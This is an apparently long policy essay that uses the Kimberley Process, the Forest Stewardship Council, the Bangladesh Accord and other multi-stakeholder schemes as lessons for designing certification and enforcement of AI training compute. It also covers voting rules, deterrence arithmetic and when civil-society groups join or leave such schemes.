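Critics can also inflate the figure. JCK's *No, 25% of Diamonds Are Not Blood Diamonds* traces a claim that a quarter of all diamonds in shops are blood diamonds to a researcher who gave the magazine no real justification for it. Some people count every stone from a troubled country, including those from mines with no history of violence. Violence also comes and goes, so whoever does the counting has to decide how long a mine's stones should be classed as blood diamonds.

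Peace explains part of the fall under any definition. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme formally started. Angola's main rebel group had controlled 60–70% of the country's diamond production, according to *The Truth About Diamonds* (2006) by Global Witness, a campaign group that helped create the scheme. Global Witness credited peace agreements with the reduction and warned that diamonds could fund more wars unless governments tightened their controls.

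### Did the scheme reduce fighting?

Binzel and colleagues provide the best evidence for the defenders. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across, and identified 689 where geology and rivers make alluvial diamonds likely. These diamonds, which people can dig out of river gravel with simple tools, are the kind that usually financed rebels. The researchers then compared how often these squares and the others had at least one battle in a year, from 1997 to 2013.

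Before the scheme, 8.6% of the diamond squares had a battle in a typical year. From 2002 to 2005, that share fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the other squares, and the difference lasted until the end of the study. Binzel and colleagues count 2002 as the scheme's first year because the scheme's members had asked countries that could already issue certificates to begin that March.

The timing makes it hard to separate the scheme's effect from that of the peace agreements. When Binzel and colleagues left out Angola and Sierra Leone, the early effect shrank by about half and was only weakly significant. The later results were more robust, with reductions of 4.0 points in 2006–2009 and 4.5 points in 2010–2013 outside those two countries. Squares suited to alluvial gold, which the scheme doesn't cover, showed no similar decline.

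Another test compared diamond squares with other squares in the same country and year. This removes any change that affected a whole country equally, and it still showed reductions of 4.5 points in the first period and 3.7 in the second. A peace agreement could also produce these reductions if the war had been fought mainly around the diamond fields. But the results outside Angola and Sierra Leone make it likely that the scheme did some good. The 2022 trade study found that the scheme makes armed conflict a greater obstacle to exporting diamonds, which suggests how it helped.

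The fighting data count only battles between organised armed groups, so they leave out attacks by soldiers on unarmed miners. This omission matters for the later disputes.

Defenders also point to growth in legal trade. The Kimberley Process reports that Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports grew a hundredfold after the war ended in 2002. Exports would have recovered somewhat anyway, but sales that pass through an export office are much easier to tax. In November 2026 India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, praised the scheme as an example of governments, industry and civil society working together. According to News India Times, he considered voluntary, consensus-based arrangements the most successful and warned that stricter supply-chain standards could become disguised trade barriers for developing countries.

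### Côte d'Ivoire, the Central African Republic, Venezuela and Zimbabwe

According to IPIS, the scheme stopped only a handful of shipments from Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, the two countries under official embargo, while hundreds of thousands of carats reached world markets. Half a million carats over 15 years would be about 0.03% of total production over that period at today's rate. The official share could therefore be accurate even though the embargoes largely failed.

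Venezuela broke the rules for several years and ignored repeated messages from the scheme before it agreed to withdraw in 2008. The other members never had to reach consensus on expelling it. Withdrawal ended its legal diamond trade with them but did not show where its diamonds went. Venezuela returned in 2016.

The Marange fields in Zimbabwe were a harder case because critics accused the state's own security forces of violence there. The stones fell outside the definition of conflict diamonds because no rebels were involved. In March 2011 the scheme's chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, allowed Marange exports with immediate effect. *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* (Rukuni, 2011) reports that the United States threatened to act against anyone who bought the diamonds, because one of the major partners in the mines was under American sanctions.

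In June the civil-society observers declared no confidence in the scheme. The *Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition Statement* (2011) objected that a proposed agreement with Zimbabwe would neither protect people living and working in Marange nor keep large quantities of illicit stones off the market. The scheme later approved exports from companies in the Marange fields, and Global Witness left that December. In *Has the Kimberly Process Lost Its Sparkle*, Brown blamed the scheme's reliance on governments, its consensus rule and its lack of an independent body to run it.

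The case for approval was that a ban could have pushed all of Marange's output into smuggling, where even the scheme's weak controls would not have applied. But a jeweller could not learn from a certificate how soldiers had treated the miners. More disclosure might not have solved this. Marume and Finn (2026) argue in *The architecture of opacity* that the secrecy of Zimbabwe's diamond industry is deliberate, and that ordinary transparency rules can hide corruption further.

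### The Civil Society Coalition's diagnosis

In their joint analysis, IPIS and the Coalition argue that the scheme gives governments a reason to hide problems, because admitting a weakness in their controls casts doubt on their own certificates. The scheme assumes that a state can guarantee its whole diamond trade once it has passed a law and appointed an authority, which is unrealistic where many people dig for diamonds by hand.

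Companies don't have to undergo independent audits or publish the results, so other governments have no independent data to check a certificate against. The core document mentions independent auditors only as part of the industry's voluntary system of warranties, under which sellers promise on their invoices that the diamonds are conflict-free. Sellers may base this promise on personal knowledge or on a written guarantee from their supplier, so a false statement early in the chain can be repeated on later invoices.

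The analysis also finds that reviews have become rarer and shallower, that hardly anyone follows up their recommendations, and that confidentiality hides the results. Trading centres can issue any number of mixed-origin certificates without naming the countries of origin. Yet sellers present the certificate as a general ethical seal. IPIS and the Coalition point out that the certificate still accompanies Russian diamonds and diamonds that the Wagner mercenary group trades in the Central African Republic.

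Some critics of the Kimberley Process would rather rely on due diligence, in which companies look for risks in their own supply chains, reduce them and submit to independent audits. They admit that this approach has had uneven results. They also criticise Kimberley for giving only a yes-or-no answer on whether diamonds may be traded, which leaves little room for gradual improvement. This criticism is less convincing than the one about audits. The ban on trade with non-members needs a yes-or-no answer, and it is the main reason for a country to join. A scheme could keep the ban and still require company audits.

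### Attempts to change the definition

Rapaport reported that a three-year review ended in New Delhi in November 2019 without a broader definition of conflict diamonds, although the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, wanted the definition to include human-rights abuses, labour rights and all systemic violence.

In 2023 the plenary failed for the first time to agree on a closing communiqué. Ukraine, with support from the United States, Britain and others, had asked the scheme to examine whether Russia's diamonds were funding its invasion. Russia refused to accept a text that acknowledged the request, according to TRT World.

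Another three-year effort to redefine conflict diamonds ended without a vote in Dubai in November 2025. The World Diamond Council described the draft as covering forced and child labour, corruption, and systemic violence by states or private groups, according to Jewellery Monthly's *Kimberley Process Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds* (2025). Rapaport described the change as covering more kinds of armed group, called it slow and symbolic, and expected members to veto anything stronger. All the African producing countries supported the draft. *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025) reports that the Council blamed a small number of participants for blocking it.

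African producers said that Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom vetoed the draft, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Finally Secures 2026 Chair*. The Civil Society Coalition said that vetoes came from all sides. If the producers are right, two of the governments that had wanted the scheme to look at Russia's diamonds also helped to stop a broader definition. Under consensus, any government can block a reform, whether it finds the reform too weak or too strong.

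In New Delhi, from 30 November to 4 December 2026, the scheme tried again to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds. Ronnie VanderLinden, the Council's new president, told the opening session that it needed "a decision on two words", not three more years of talks. The delegates left without a decision, and the Coalition said they still could not agree even on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russia, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. They did agree on how to fund the secretariat until 2029, on its budget for 2027 and on the scheme's next leader, Ghana, which takes over in 2027.

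### Diamonds and chips compared

This history is encouraging for tracking AI hardware. According to the World Diamond Council, about 1.5 million people dig for diamonds by hand. Advanced AI chips come from a few companies, and most already have a known owner. The Kimberley Process first requires a record at export, when a stone may already have changed hands several times, whereas a chip registry could start at the factory with a serial number.

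Tracking what the chips do is harder. When a diamond reaches the importing country, a second government can check its weight against the certificate. A training run produces a file, which the developer can copy or keep in its own building, and which need not pass through customs. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's records can provide a similar check, but a developer with its own data centres has no second party to provide one.

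The Kimberley Process relies on paperwork partly because it has no agreed test of a diamond's origin. A verifier can repeat parts of a declared training run, which is impossible with the mining of a diamond. A compute scheme that accepted a developer's documents without re-running anything would have the same weakness as Kimberley, even though re-running parts of the work could reduce it.

Models built from other models pose a problem much like that of mixed-origin certificates. A certificate for a small distilled model could state its training compute correctly but leave out the much larger model whose outputs it was trained on. The certificate should name every model that supplied weights or training data, give each one's certificate number, and mark any that have no certificate. Kimberley's controls end at polishing, and a compute certificate that ended at pre-training would leave a similar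 gap by missing the reinforcement learning that follows.

Governments that certified their own developers would have the same reason to hide problems as governments that certify their own diamonds. A state might be reluctant to report that its leading developer had hidden a training run, especially if the run was useful to its army. Trager and colleagues' plan for an international body to certify states would have this problem unless the body could also inspect companies.

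A definition fixed by consensus would also become outdated faster in AI. Kimberley's definition has lasted more than 20 years, while the largest training runs can grow far beyond a fixed compute threshold in two years. A scheme could give its threshold an expiry date, so that members would have to agree to keep it as well as to change it. But a member that wanted no threshold could then block the renewal. It would be safer to let an independent technical panel set the threshold if the members failed to agree by the deadline.

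A compute scheme should also be careful about making its own version of the 1% claim, such as that developers declare 99% of large training runs. Nobody can calculate that share without knowing how many runs were hidden. The scheme could instead publish the share of known frontier chips that its members own and the number of chip-hours that its verifiers could not explain.

The ban on trade with outsiders may be the hardest part of the Kimberley Process to copy. The nearest equivalent would be for chip makers and cloud companies to refuse to supply developers that lack a certificate. Such a ban should be easier to police than the diamond trade because there are so few chip makers, but these companies would have to turn away some of their largest customers and would probably do so only if governments required it.

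## Votes, penalties and reasons to comply

A ban on dealing with outsiders works only if a scheme can expel a member that cheats, which is hard under a consensus rule like the Kimberley Process's. A compute scheme should settle its rules before a verifier finds a violation, because afterwards the accused company will dispute the rules as well as the facts.

Suppose the verifier cannot explain what 30,000 of the developer's 80,000 chips did. Somebody has to open an investigation, decide whether the gap is a breach, suspend the certificate and hear the developer's appeal. The developer may escape a penalty if its allies control any one of these steps.

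The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. Imagine a board with four members each from companies, civil society and governments, all of whom attend and vote:

| Rule for imposing a penalty | Votes needed | Members who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | Any 1 |
| Two-thirds majority | 8 | Any 5 |
| Simple majority | 7 | Any 6 |
| Majority with at least two votes from each group | 7 | Any 6, or 3 from one group |

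The four companies could protect one another under the first and last rules, but would need outside help under the other two.

A scheme can also change what happens when the board fails to agree. It could require its staff to suspend a certificate whenever unexplained compute exceeds a published limit, and have the board vote only on lifting the suspension. The developer's allies would then have to win a vote to lift the suspension, instead of only having to block a vote to impose it. But a mistaken finding would immediately hurt an honest company, which would need a quick appeal to people who took no part in the suspension and don't work for its competitors.

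### Equal votes at the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for certifying forests and wood products, uses the last rule in the table for its 12-member board. FSC members make the most important decisions at a General Assembly. A 2014 version of the FSC's *Statutes* gives a third of the votes each to an economic, an environmental and a social chamber. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. If a hundred more timber companies joined, they would dilute the votes of other businesses but not those of environmental groups.

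The Forest Stewardship Council's *Rules of Procedure for the FSC GA 2025* (2025) require a motion to win a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of all votes. A motion with 51% support in the economic chamber and 75% in each of the others passes with 67% overall. A motion with 49% in the economic chamber and unanimous support elsewhere fails, despite having 83% overall. About a sixth of all votes can therefore block a motion if they are all in the same chamber.

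This stops companies from weakening a standard against the wishes of environmental groups, but also lets them block a stronger one. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, a critical account of the 2022 assembly, reports complaints that the wood industry organises to veto the most important changes. Adding a chamber would give another group representation and a veto. The Forest Stewardship Council's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a proposal for an Indigenous chamber. If four chambers had equal votes, an eighth of all votes could block a motion.

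Chambers with equal voting power would suit a compute scheme's basic rules, such as who may join and what verifiers may see, but they would be too slow to update its compute threshold. The FSC's assembly normally meets every three years, and training compute that grows four- to fivefold a year would increase 64- to 125-fold in that time.

The FSC's rules for expelling members are less reassuring. Any board member can start the process, and so can an ordinary member with two supporters. The accused has a month to respond and another month to challenge the board's preliminary conclusion. A challenge goes to the General Assembly, whose decision is final, so the accused's competitors and critics help decide the appeal. But a member can resign with two months' notice and lose only its dues and membership. A compute scheme should keep jurisdiction over a company that resigns during an investigation,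 and publish the result.

The FSC accredits separate certification bodies to inspect forests and companies. It bars these bodies from its board but lets them vote in the economic chamber, alongside the businesses that hire them. Compute verifiers that depend on developers for work should have no vote on standards or penalties.

### MSI Integrity's study of 40 schemes

The FSC is one of 40 international schemes in MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which assesses whether schemes that set standards for companies or governments protected the people those standards were meant to help. The report draws on ten years of work by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began as a project at Harvard Law School. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, observed meetings and reviewed earlier studies.

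Nearly all the schemes that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body had both industry and civil-society representatives on it. Only 13% included people from affected groups, such as farm workers or communities near mines, and these people never held a majority. Civil-society members had to win over companies to pass reforms, and long procedures used up their limited money and staff time.

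Enforcement was weak too. Most schemes did not require unannounced audits. Cases could stall when a member disputed a finding, and some members withdrew to avoid fixing a problem. Only 11 of the 18 schemes that could discipline members published a list of those they had suspended or expelled, and seven of the 27 schemes with a complaints procedure disclosed specific outcomes. Audits also missed serious dangers. MSI Integrity cites a garment factory in Pakistan certified as safe three weeks before a fire killed nearly 300 workers.

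The study concludes that such schemes can build trust and help companies learn, but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights, hold companies accountable or provide a remedy for abuse. It recommends that governments treat the existence of a scheme as a sign that laws are missing.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence on results. MSI Integrity says it mainly examined the schemes' design and public information because it lacked the means to measure the effects of all 40 on the ground. Only five of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their own effects on people in the previous five years. The study therefore shows that most schemes could not demonstrate success, not that they did no good. Being unable to demonstrate success is still a serious failing for a certification scheme, because it asks the public to rely on its word.

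Bennett Freeman, who helped create or run four of these schemes, argues in *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that it is too early to give up on them. He says their founders meant them to supplement, not replace, governments that could not or would not act. It is also hard to prove that a scheme prevented an abuse. But he concedes faults in all four. For example, the Fair Labor Association had no trade unions on its board, and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which cover guards at mines and oil sites, disclosed too little to outsiders.

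Freeman has a personal stake in the schemes' reputation, but like MSI Integrity, he wants binding law alongside voluntary schemes. They disagree mainly about whether the schemes are worth repairing. Later research on complaints gives each side some support. Harrison and Wielga (2023) studied six complaints procedures and found that design and setting affected the results, but that even the best procedures produced remedies only in certain kinds of case.

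MSI Integrity's findings on surprise audits and withdrawals apply directly to compute. A developer that knows when an inspector will arrive can rearrange its computing jobs, and one that can leave the scheme before a ruling has little to fear from it. The findings on complaints matter less, because a false compute declaration may have no identifiable victim who could complain.

### The Bangladesh Accord

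In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Trade unions and labour-rights groups then negotiated the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with clothing brands. Unlike most of the schemes MSI Integrity studied, the Accord is a legally binding agreement between the brands and the unions.

The Accord obliged its 217 signatory brands to require essential safety work at their factories, to help pay for it where necessary, and to stop buying from factories that missed the deadlines, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network, one of four labour-rights groups in the coalition behind the agreement. A factory owner who ignored an inspector could therefore lose several large customers at once. A brand that kept buying from that factory would break its contract with the unions.

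Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord with sweeping improvements in building safety. He attributes them to its legal force, the duty to drop unsafe suppliers and the real power workers' representatives had in running it. Other labour conditions did not improve in the same way. By late 2014 and 2015, the government was rejecting a growing share of applications to register unions. A general improvement in Bangladeshi labour conditions is therefore a less likely explanation for the safety gains, although the attention after Rana Plaza probably helped.

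Brands and unions have renewed the agreement several times, most recently in 2023. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* counts 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers as of September 2026. It also publishes each factory's progress, including whether repairs are behind schedule. The RMG Sustainability Council carries out the inspections. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives these figures for the end of June:

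| Safety problems | Number found | Corrected, according to inspectors | Corrected, according to inspectors or factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall total | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |
| Boilers | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

The gap between the last two columns consists of repairs that factories have reported but inspectors have not confirmed. It is much larger for boilers, whose regular follow-up inspections started only in June 2025. A compute scheme could likewise publish separate columns for what developers declare and what verifiers have confirmed.

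Inspectors had found critical defects in 641 boilers. They had confirmed repairs to 51% of these, while 36% were shut down temporarily and 13% permanently. That accounts for all 641, so none should have been running with a known critical defect. Follow-up visits also matter, since inspectors found 39% of all problems during them.

These figures count repairs, not lives saved, and they leave out dangers that inspectors missed. They are still much better evidence of enforcement than a list of members or completed audits.

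In a compute scheme, developers would play the role of the factories, and large business customers or cloud companies could play that of the brands. These customers or cloud companies would sign a contract with civil-society groups and promise to stop dealing with a developer that refused to correct a false report. The threat would be less credible than in Bangladesh, because a clothing brand can choose among many factories, while a bank that has built its software around one developer's model may have only a few alternatives and need months to switch. The contract would be easier to enforce if it banned new purchases first and ended existing ones later.

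### When cheating pays

A company that cares only about money will comply when

p × L > G

Here p is the probability that the scheme catches and penalises a cheater, L is what the cheater then loses, and G is what it gains by cheating. The probability p depends on both the verifier finding the violation and the scheme acting on the finding. A blocked vote therefore weakens deterrence as much as a poor inspection.

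Suppose an undeclared training run would earn a developer $200 million by bringing a product to market sooner. The verifier has a 40% chance of finding the run, and if it does, the board has a 50% chance of imposing a penalty. The overall chance of a penalty, p, is therefore 20%. If the penalty costs the developer $300 million in lost contracts, its expected loss is $60 million, which is less than the $200 million gain, so cheating is profitable.

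The scheme could raise the chance of detection to 80% and the chance of a penalty to 90%. The expected loss would then be $216 million, just enough to deter the developer. If the scheme changed neither chance, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. Making the developer delete the model would reduce the required penalty to $800 million, provided that deletion took away the whole gain.

If leaving the scheme would cost the developer only $100 million in business, it can resign to avoid any larger penalty. Even if the violation were certain to be detected, the developer would lose only $100 million, half of what it gains. A voluntary scheme therefore can't deter a violation that is worth more to a member than its membership, however good the verifier is.

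The scheme could prevent this exit with a binding contract or a deposit that members forfeit. But companies would consider the risk of a penalty before joining. Suppose six honest developers would gain $100 million, $60 million, $40 million, $20 million, $10 million and $4 million a year from membership, after fees. Each has a 5% chance every year of being wrongly penalized, perhaps because poor records look like a hidden training run.

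| Penalty | Expected yearly cost to an honest member | Developers that join | Value of p needed to deter a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | 5 | Impossible |
| $300 million | $15 million | 4 | Above 67% |
| $1 billion | $50 million | 2 | Above 20% |
| $3 billion | $150 million | 0 | Above 7% |

The penalties that work best in theory leave the scheme with few members or none. A developer that plans to cheat has even more reason to stay out, so the remaining members may be the ones that least need checking. Better verification eases the problem. If the chance of a wrongful penalty fell to 1%, four developers instead of two would join at a penalty of $1 billion. A fair appeals process would help in the same way.

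The inequality leaves out motives such as conviction, pride and fear of scandal. MSI Integrity accepts that voluntary schemes can achieve good results when companies are committed, but found that the schemes could do little once that commitment broke down. A scheme whose members face strong competition should not depend on goodwill alone.

### Sources of pressure

To keep its members while imposing serious penalties, a scheme has to make membership more valuable or staying out more costly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) gives several reasons for companies to seek certification, including easier access to foreign markets, less duplicated compliance work and lower liability risk. The pressure could come from five places:

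| Source | What a developer could lose | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Fines or the right to sell a model | The company can't resign | Slow to change and limited by borders |
| Public procurement | Government contracts | A buyer can set its own conditions | Little effect on developers with few public contracts |
| Insurance | Cover, or a lower premium | The insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk | A hidden run may never lead to a claim |
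| Investors | Capital, or a higher share price | They can demand information before they invest | They share the profits of undetected cheating |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Computing power for the next model | Few suppliers, and a large loss | They must turn away major customers |

Maximum fines differ greatly between laws. California's maximum of $1 million per violation could not deter a violation that gains a company $200 million, even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum of 3% of global turnover would be $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue, which would deter a violation with the same gain if the chance of detection were above 22%. But the EU fine would apply to a breach of the AI Act, not to a false statement to a private scheme, so the certificate would need to cover figures that the law also requires.

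Procurement is probably the easiest place to start, because a government could require a certificate in new contracts without first regulating the whole industry. The weakness is that an agency that badly needed a particular model could grant an exception. Publishing every exception would at least show how often this happened.

Insurers and investors are better suited to supporting roles. An insurer might charge less for a model with a verified history, but it has little reason to care about a secret run that harms nobody. Freeman notes that investors already take part in two of the four schemes he discusses, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative and the Global Network Initiative. Investors are most useful when they could lose heavily from a false statement, but one who expects a hidden run to succeed may prefer not to ask about it.

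Cutting off the supply of new chips is potentially the strongest penalty. If losing supplies for six months would cost the developer $2 billion, a 20% chance of that loss would outweigh the $200 million gain. But the chips it already owns would keep running, so a developer that had just filled a data centre could ignore the threat for a while.

If several buyers and suppliers rely on one certificate, a developer that loses it could lose its contracts, insurance and chips together. One faulty audit could do this to an honest developer, so the scheme should hear the appeal before the heaviest penalties begin, even if it suspends the certificate at once.

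### Certifying countries instead of companies

National laws can bind every company in a country, but a developer may move its training to a country with weaker rules. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization to close this gap. It would certify countries whose laws met an international standard and whose regulators could enforce them.

Under one version of the standard, each government would license three activities: developing models above a compute threshold (for example, 10^24 FLOP), running companies that train with large amounts of compute, and operating data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would have to account for all the chips they bought, report customers that trained frontier models, and refuse to sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

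Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that didn't enforce them would risk losing its own certificate. Penalties would then apply by default, and governments would have to agree to change the rules to avoid them.

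Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee air safety, and the United States can bar the airlines of countries that fall short of the organisation's standards. Another precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publishes lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That is an impressive rise in compliance, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

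The aviation comparison is weaker on detection. An airport can identify an aircraft's home country, but a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped design an engine or write its software. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. An export ban on chips would be easier to police than an import ban on everything made with AI.

The harder problem is rivalry between powerful states. The main nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but leading AI states also want to learn one another's technical secrets. An inspector who studies a frontier developer could take its methods home. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections to each country's own regulator, which would stand between its companies and the international body. This protects secrets, but it lets governments judge their own industries, which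 is also a weakness of Kimberley.

The organisation could inspect companies directly if their government asked. That would help smaller countries that can't afford a technical regulator, but a state with something to hide would not ask. Making such inspections a condition of trade would put more pressure on that state, although Trager and colleagues expect this to be controversial and warn that it could make the ordinary certificate less attractive.

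The criteria for judging countries would also need to be chosen carefully. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes grading governments on matters such as cooperation agreements, joint investigations and rulings against foreign AI companies. A country could do well on all three and still ignore a hidden training run at home. For compute, the auditors should also test whether the national regulator can find unexplained chip-hours at the country's largest developer.

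Voting would be contentious too. The board could include other countries but reserve some seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues also want experts from civil society on the board. Powerful states may refuse to join without extra influence, but a veto would let each of them block the loss of its own certificates.

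Even a well-designed agreement could unravel if a major economy left. Other members would have to choose between cutting off a large market and breaking the rules themselves. Trager and colleagues warn that a few key departures could set off a cascade, and the mandatory trade restrictions might then become voluntary or disappear. They believe the restrictions could comply with international trade law, which allows exceptions for safety and national security, but members could not use them as an excuse for arbitrary discrimination.

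A smaller group of friendly countries could start sooner and share secrets more easily. If it included the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, it would also control much of the supply chain for advanced chips. But it would have less legitimacy elsewhere, and it would probably not include the rival whose training runs most worried its members. Trager and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with basic standards for all countries and stricter ones within the group.

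## When civil-society groups should join or leave

A civil-society group that joins a scheme's board can see documents that outsiders never see and argue with the people who write the rules. In return, the group lends the scheme credibility, and its staff spend time on board work that they could spend investigating or campaigning.

Taking part is a heavy burden on small groups' staff. While experts were drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, civil-society organisations often had one or two people following the whole process, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. A source at one non-profit said the big technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil-society organisations combined.

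In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman analysed how unhappy members of an organisation choose between leaving (exit) and staying to press for change (voice). Complaints carry more weight when the people making them might leave. But the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

A threat to leave works only if the departure would hurt the people who can grant the demand. Roughly, they should give way when

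q × R > K

Developers should concede to a civil-society group when qR is greater than K, where K is what the concession would cost them, R is the damage if the group left, and q is how much a refusal raises the chance of its leaving. Suppose it would cost the developers in a compute scheme $5 million to let civil-society members read the verifiers' full findings. Losing one of four groups would cost them $10 million in business, and a refusal raises the chance of that by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of refusing is $3 million, which is less than the cost of conceding, so they refuse. If all four groups left together, government buyers might stop accepting the certificate, which would cost the developers $100 million. Even a 10% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $10 million, so the developers should concede.

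### Global Witness and the Kimberley Process

Civil-society observers in the Kimberley Process had little leverage from threatening to leave, because the ban on trade with outsiders keeps countries in the scheme whether or not campaigners approve of it.

Global Witness had been an official observer of the Kimberley Process since 2003. In June 2011 it and other groups walked out of a meeting over diamond exports from the Marange fields in Zimbabwe, according to a news agency report in Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). The Civil Society Coalition boycotted the yearly plenary in Kinshasa that autumn, and the governments approved a deal on Marange without the coalition.

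In a statement published by Global Witness, the Coalition said the deal cut any meaningful link between exports and the reforms Zimbabwe had promised in 2009. The deal also took away the official status that had promised local activists monitoring Marange some protection from arrest and harassment. The Coalition had no vote, so it might have lost both points even if it had attended, but its absence did not delay the decision.

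Global Witness left on 5 December 2011. It said the scheme had failed three tests, in Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, and that most consumers still could not tell whether their diamonds paid for violence. It called for independent audits of companies' supply chains and for governments to make such standards law. Annie Dunnebacke, a senior campaigner at the group, told JCK that the decision was permanent and that the group had reached "the point of diminishing returns". Ruling out a return made the message clear, but it also meant that the scheme could not win the group back by reforming.

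Partnership Africa Canada, the other non-profit that had helped to found the scheme, agreed with every reason Global Witness gave for leaving, but stayed. Its research director, Alan Martin, told JCK that it would push harder for reform in 2012, when the United States took the chair, and warned that other groups might consider leaving if the scheme was still slow to reform at the end of that year. The organisation, by then renamed IMPACT, left five years later, in December 2017. IMPACT (2017) said that the certificate was by then giving consumers "a false confidence" and that members of the scheme increasingly tolerated personal attacks on civil-society representatives.

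### Secret orders and the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) resembles a compute scheme more closely, because it relies on confidential assessments of technology companies. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human-rights groups, investors and academics. Its members agreed on principles for protecting privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship, and outside assessors examine how the companies apply these principles.

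The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was a member from the start. It resigned on 10 October 2013, after documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how the US government secretly obtained data from internet companies. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) explained that companies could not talk about the secret orders they received. EFF therefore could not sign joint statements about the security of their products, and did not believe that any audit, "no matter how independent", would uncover what the government had done.

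In its resignation letter, EFF did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it listed what it had gained from five years of membership, including joint work against a British surveillance bill. It said it would stay out until US surveillance was seriously reformed. The GNI could not deliver those reforms, so the resignation put little pressure on it and mainly protected EFF's own credibility.

Human Rights First (2014), which stayed in the GNI and had a seat on its board, confirmed that the GNI had been unable to assess how Google, Microsoft and Yahoo responded to requests from the National Security Agency, because of limits on what companies could disclose. It still praised the three companies for submitting to a credible independent review. It disagreed with the group that left about whether an assessment with that gap deserved their support. In a compute scheme, classified work could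 leave the same gap. A group could reasonably support a certificate for one declared run but refuse to support one that covers the whole company.

Two later departures had different causes. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objected that the board had retreated from checking whether companies complied with the GNI's standards, and had settled the terms for admitting seven telecoms companies before fixing this. The centre also thought the GNI's yearly budget of well under $1 million was far too small. It offered to return if the GNI fixed these problems, which the GNI could do itself. A few months later, Human Rights in China, a founding member, said in *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership* (2016) that it still valued the GNI's principles but would put its resources into other work.

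Some groups never joined the GNI. The members of European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, discussed joining in 2010 and found no support for it. The association's director, Joe McNamee, told Computerworld (*NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*) that any diligent group keeps its memberships under constant review.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

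Having many seats does not guarantee civil-society groups influence. Technology companies set up the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice for AI. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, and over half were non-profit, civic or human-rights organisations, according to VentureBeat (2020). That month the digital-rights group Access Now resigned after about a year as a member, saying civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there.

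In its letter, Access Now said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technology for mass surveillance, and saw no chance that the Partnership would agree. The Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold facial recognition.

The second disagreement was foreseeable. Access Now said when it joined that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. A body that seeks agreement between the sellers of a technology and people who want to ban it will rarely endorse the ban. Joining was a mistake, but Access Now lost little because it left after a year.

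Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes as progress. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but outsiders could not check this because she declined to name the companies. The Partnership also rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so a civil-society member could share the credit or blame for a paper it had barely influenced.

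### The drafting of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act called for a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the law. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it from September 2024, with about 1,000 participants from companies, civil society, universities and elsewhere. The Commission divided the work among four groups and planned three rounds of drafting. It said participants could comment during each meeting or in writing within two weeks.

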